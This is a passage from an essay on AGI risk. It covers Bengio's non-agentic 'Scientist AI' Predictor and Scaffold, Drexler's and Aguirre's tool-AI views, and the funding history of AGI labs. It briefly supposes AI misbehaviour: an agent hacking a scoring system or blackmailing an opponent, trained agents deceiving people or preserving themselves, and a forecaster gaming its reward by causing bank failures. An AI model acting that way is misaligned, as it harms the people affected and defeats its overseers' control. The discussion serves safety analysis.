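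Generality is more dangerous when combined with autonomy and high capability. Deep Blue was built to win at chess and endangered nobody, because all it could do was choose chess moves. A general agent with the same aim and an internet connection could also consider hacking the scoring system or blackmailing its opponent. If it were autonomous, it could try this without asking first, and a highly capable agent might succeed.

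In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that Tool AI could give people almost everything they want from AI. He is more cautious about its safety, calling such tools "(probably, in principle) manageable", and he considers concentrated power a real danger even without AGI.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, makes a more technical proposal with his colleagues in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The paper argues that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves. It recommends instead building a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Such a system could speed up research and serve as a guardrail by judging whether another system's proposed action is dangerous.

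A system that only makes predictions can still do harm. Suppose developers train one to forecast bank failures and reward it whenever a published forecast comes true. Announcing that a bank will fail can start a run on it, so the system could learn to raise its score by naming fragile banks and helping to cause their failure, even if nobody intended it to.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, describes a Predictor designed to remove this incentive. The Predictor learns from statements that include their context, so that "the minister said the bank is safe" stays distinct from "the bank is safe". It is trained to give the probabilities that the evidence supports and is never rewarded for what happens after it answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) describes the other half of the design, a separate Scaffold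 that decides which outputs people see. The Scaffold is supposed to follow criteria that its designers write down in advance and that others can audit.

Bengio's Predictor would be as general as any language model, since people could ask it about anything. He gives up autonomy but keeps generality. The same is largely true of Drexler, whose translator may know almost everything.

The main reply is that somebody will turn the Predictor back into an autonomous system. A short program could query the Predictor for the action most likely to make a company richer, carry it out, and repeat the process. Bengio's team says that its guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent. Many customers want agents, because an agent that finishes a job saves more time than an adviser that describes how to do it. A company that refuses to sell agents may lose business to one that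 sells them.

People can also do great harm with a narrow tool. A program that designs toxins needs no autonomy to be dangerous if a person will follow its instructions, and Drexler warns that services could help criminals or make games more addictive. These replies show that non-agentic systems wouldn't be enough to prevent harm on their own, but the incidents of 2026 suggest that autonomy isn't harmless either. Bengio's approach at least leaves the dangerous step to people, who can regulate it.

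### What the goal did to the field

*Keep the Future Human* notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific aim of developing AGI. According to the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, companies such as OpenAI revived interest in the term during the 2010s, using it first as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass people, and later for marketing.

At an event recorded in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru described how these companies started. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped to fund DeepMind. After Google bought it, Musk and others who didn't trust Google with AGI started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic. Gebru is hostile to the companies and attributes much of this to panic and vanity. A simpler explanation is that anyone who expects the first AGI to decide the future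 has a strong reason not to leave it to somebody else. That belief also makes the goal inspiring, and it tends to increase the number of companies racing to build AGI.

The goal also justifies spending a great deal on one model, since a general model can be sold in every market. This has shifted research towards organisations that can pay for such models. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the computing needed for leading models has been doubling every few months, and that even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies use. These companies therefore have a large say in what the field works on. Talk of AGI is probably not the only cause, because language models that earn money would have attracted investors without it.

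Recruitment also changed. Gebru recalled that about ten years earlier a researcher could avoid people who talked about saving the world with AI, but by 2023 those people were central to the field's funding. Torres, a former member of that community, remembered how hard it had been to get scientists such as Bengio to take superintelligence seriously.

In October 2026, Bengio published an open letter in the newsletter Transformer to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He urged anyone who puts safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

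His own organisation, LawZero, is a small alternative. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the organisation as a nonprofit working on AI that is safe by design. It had raised just over $35 million, including a grant from the Gates Foundation. By Gebru's account, Anthropic had received hundreds of millions by 2023 from backers worried about AGI.
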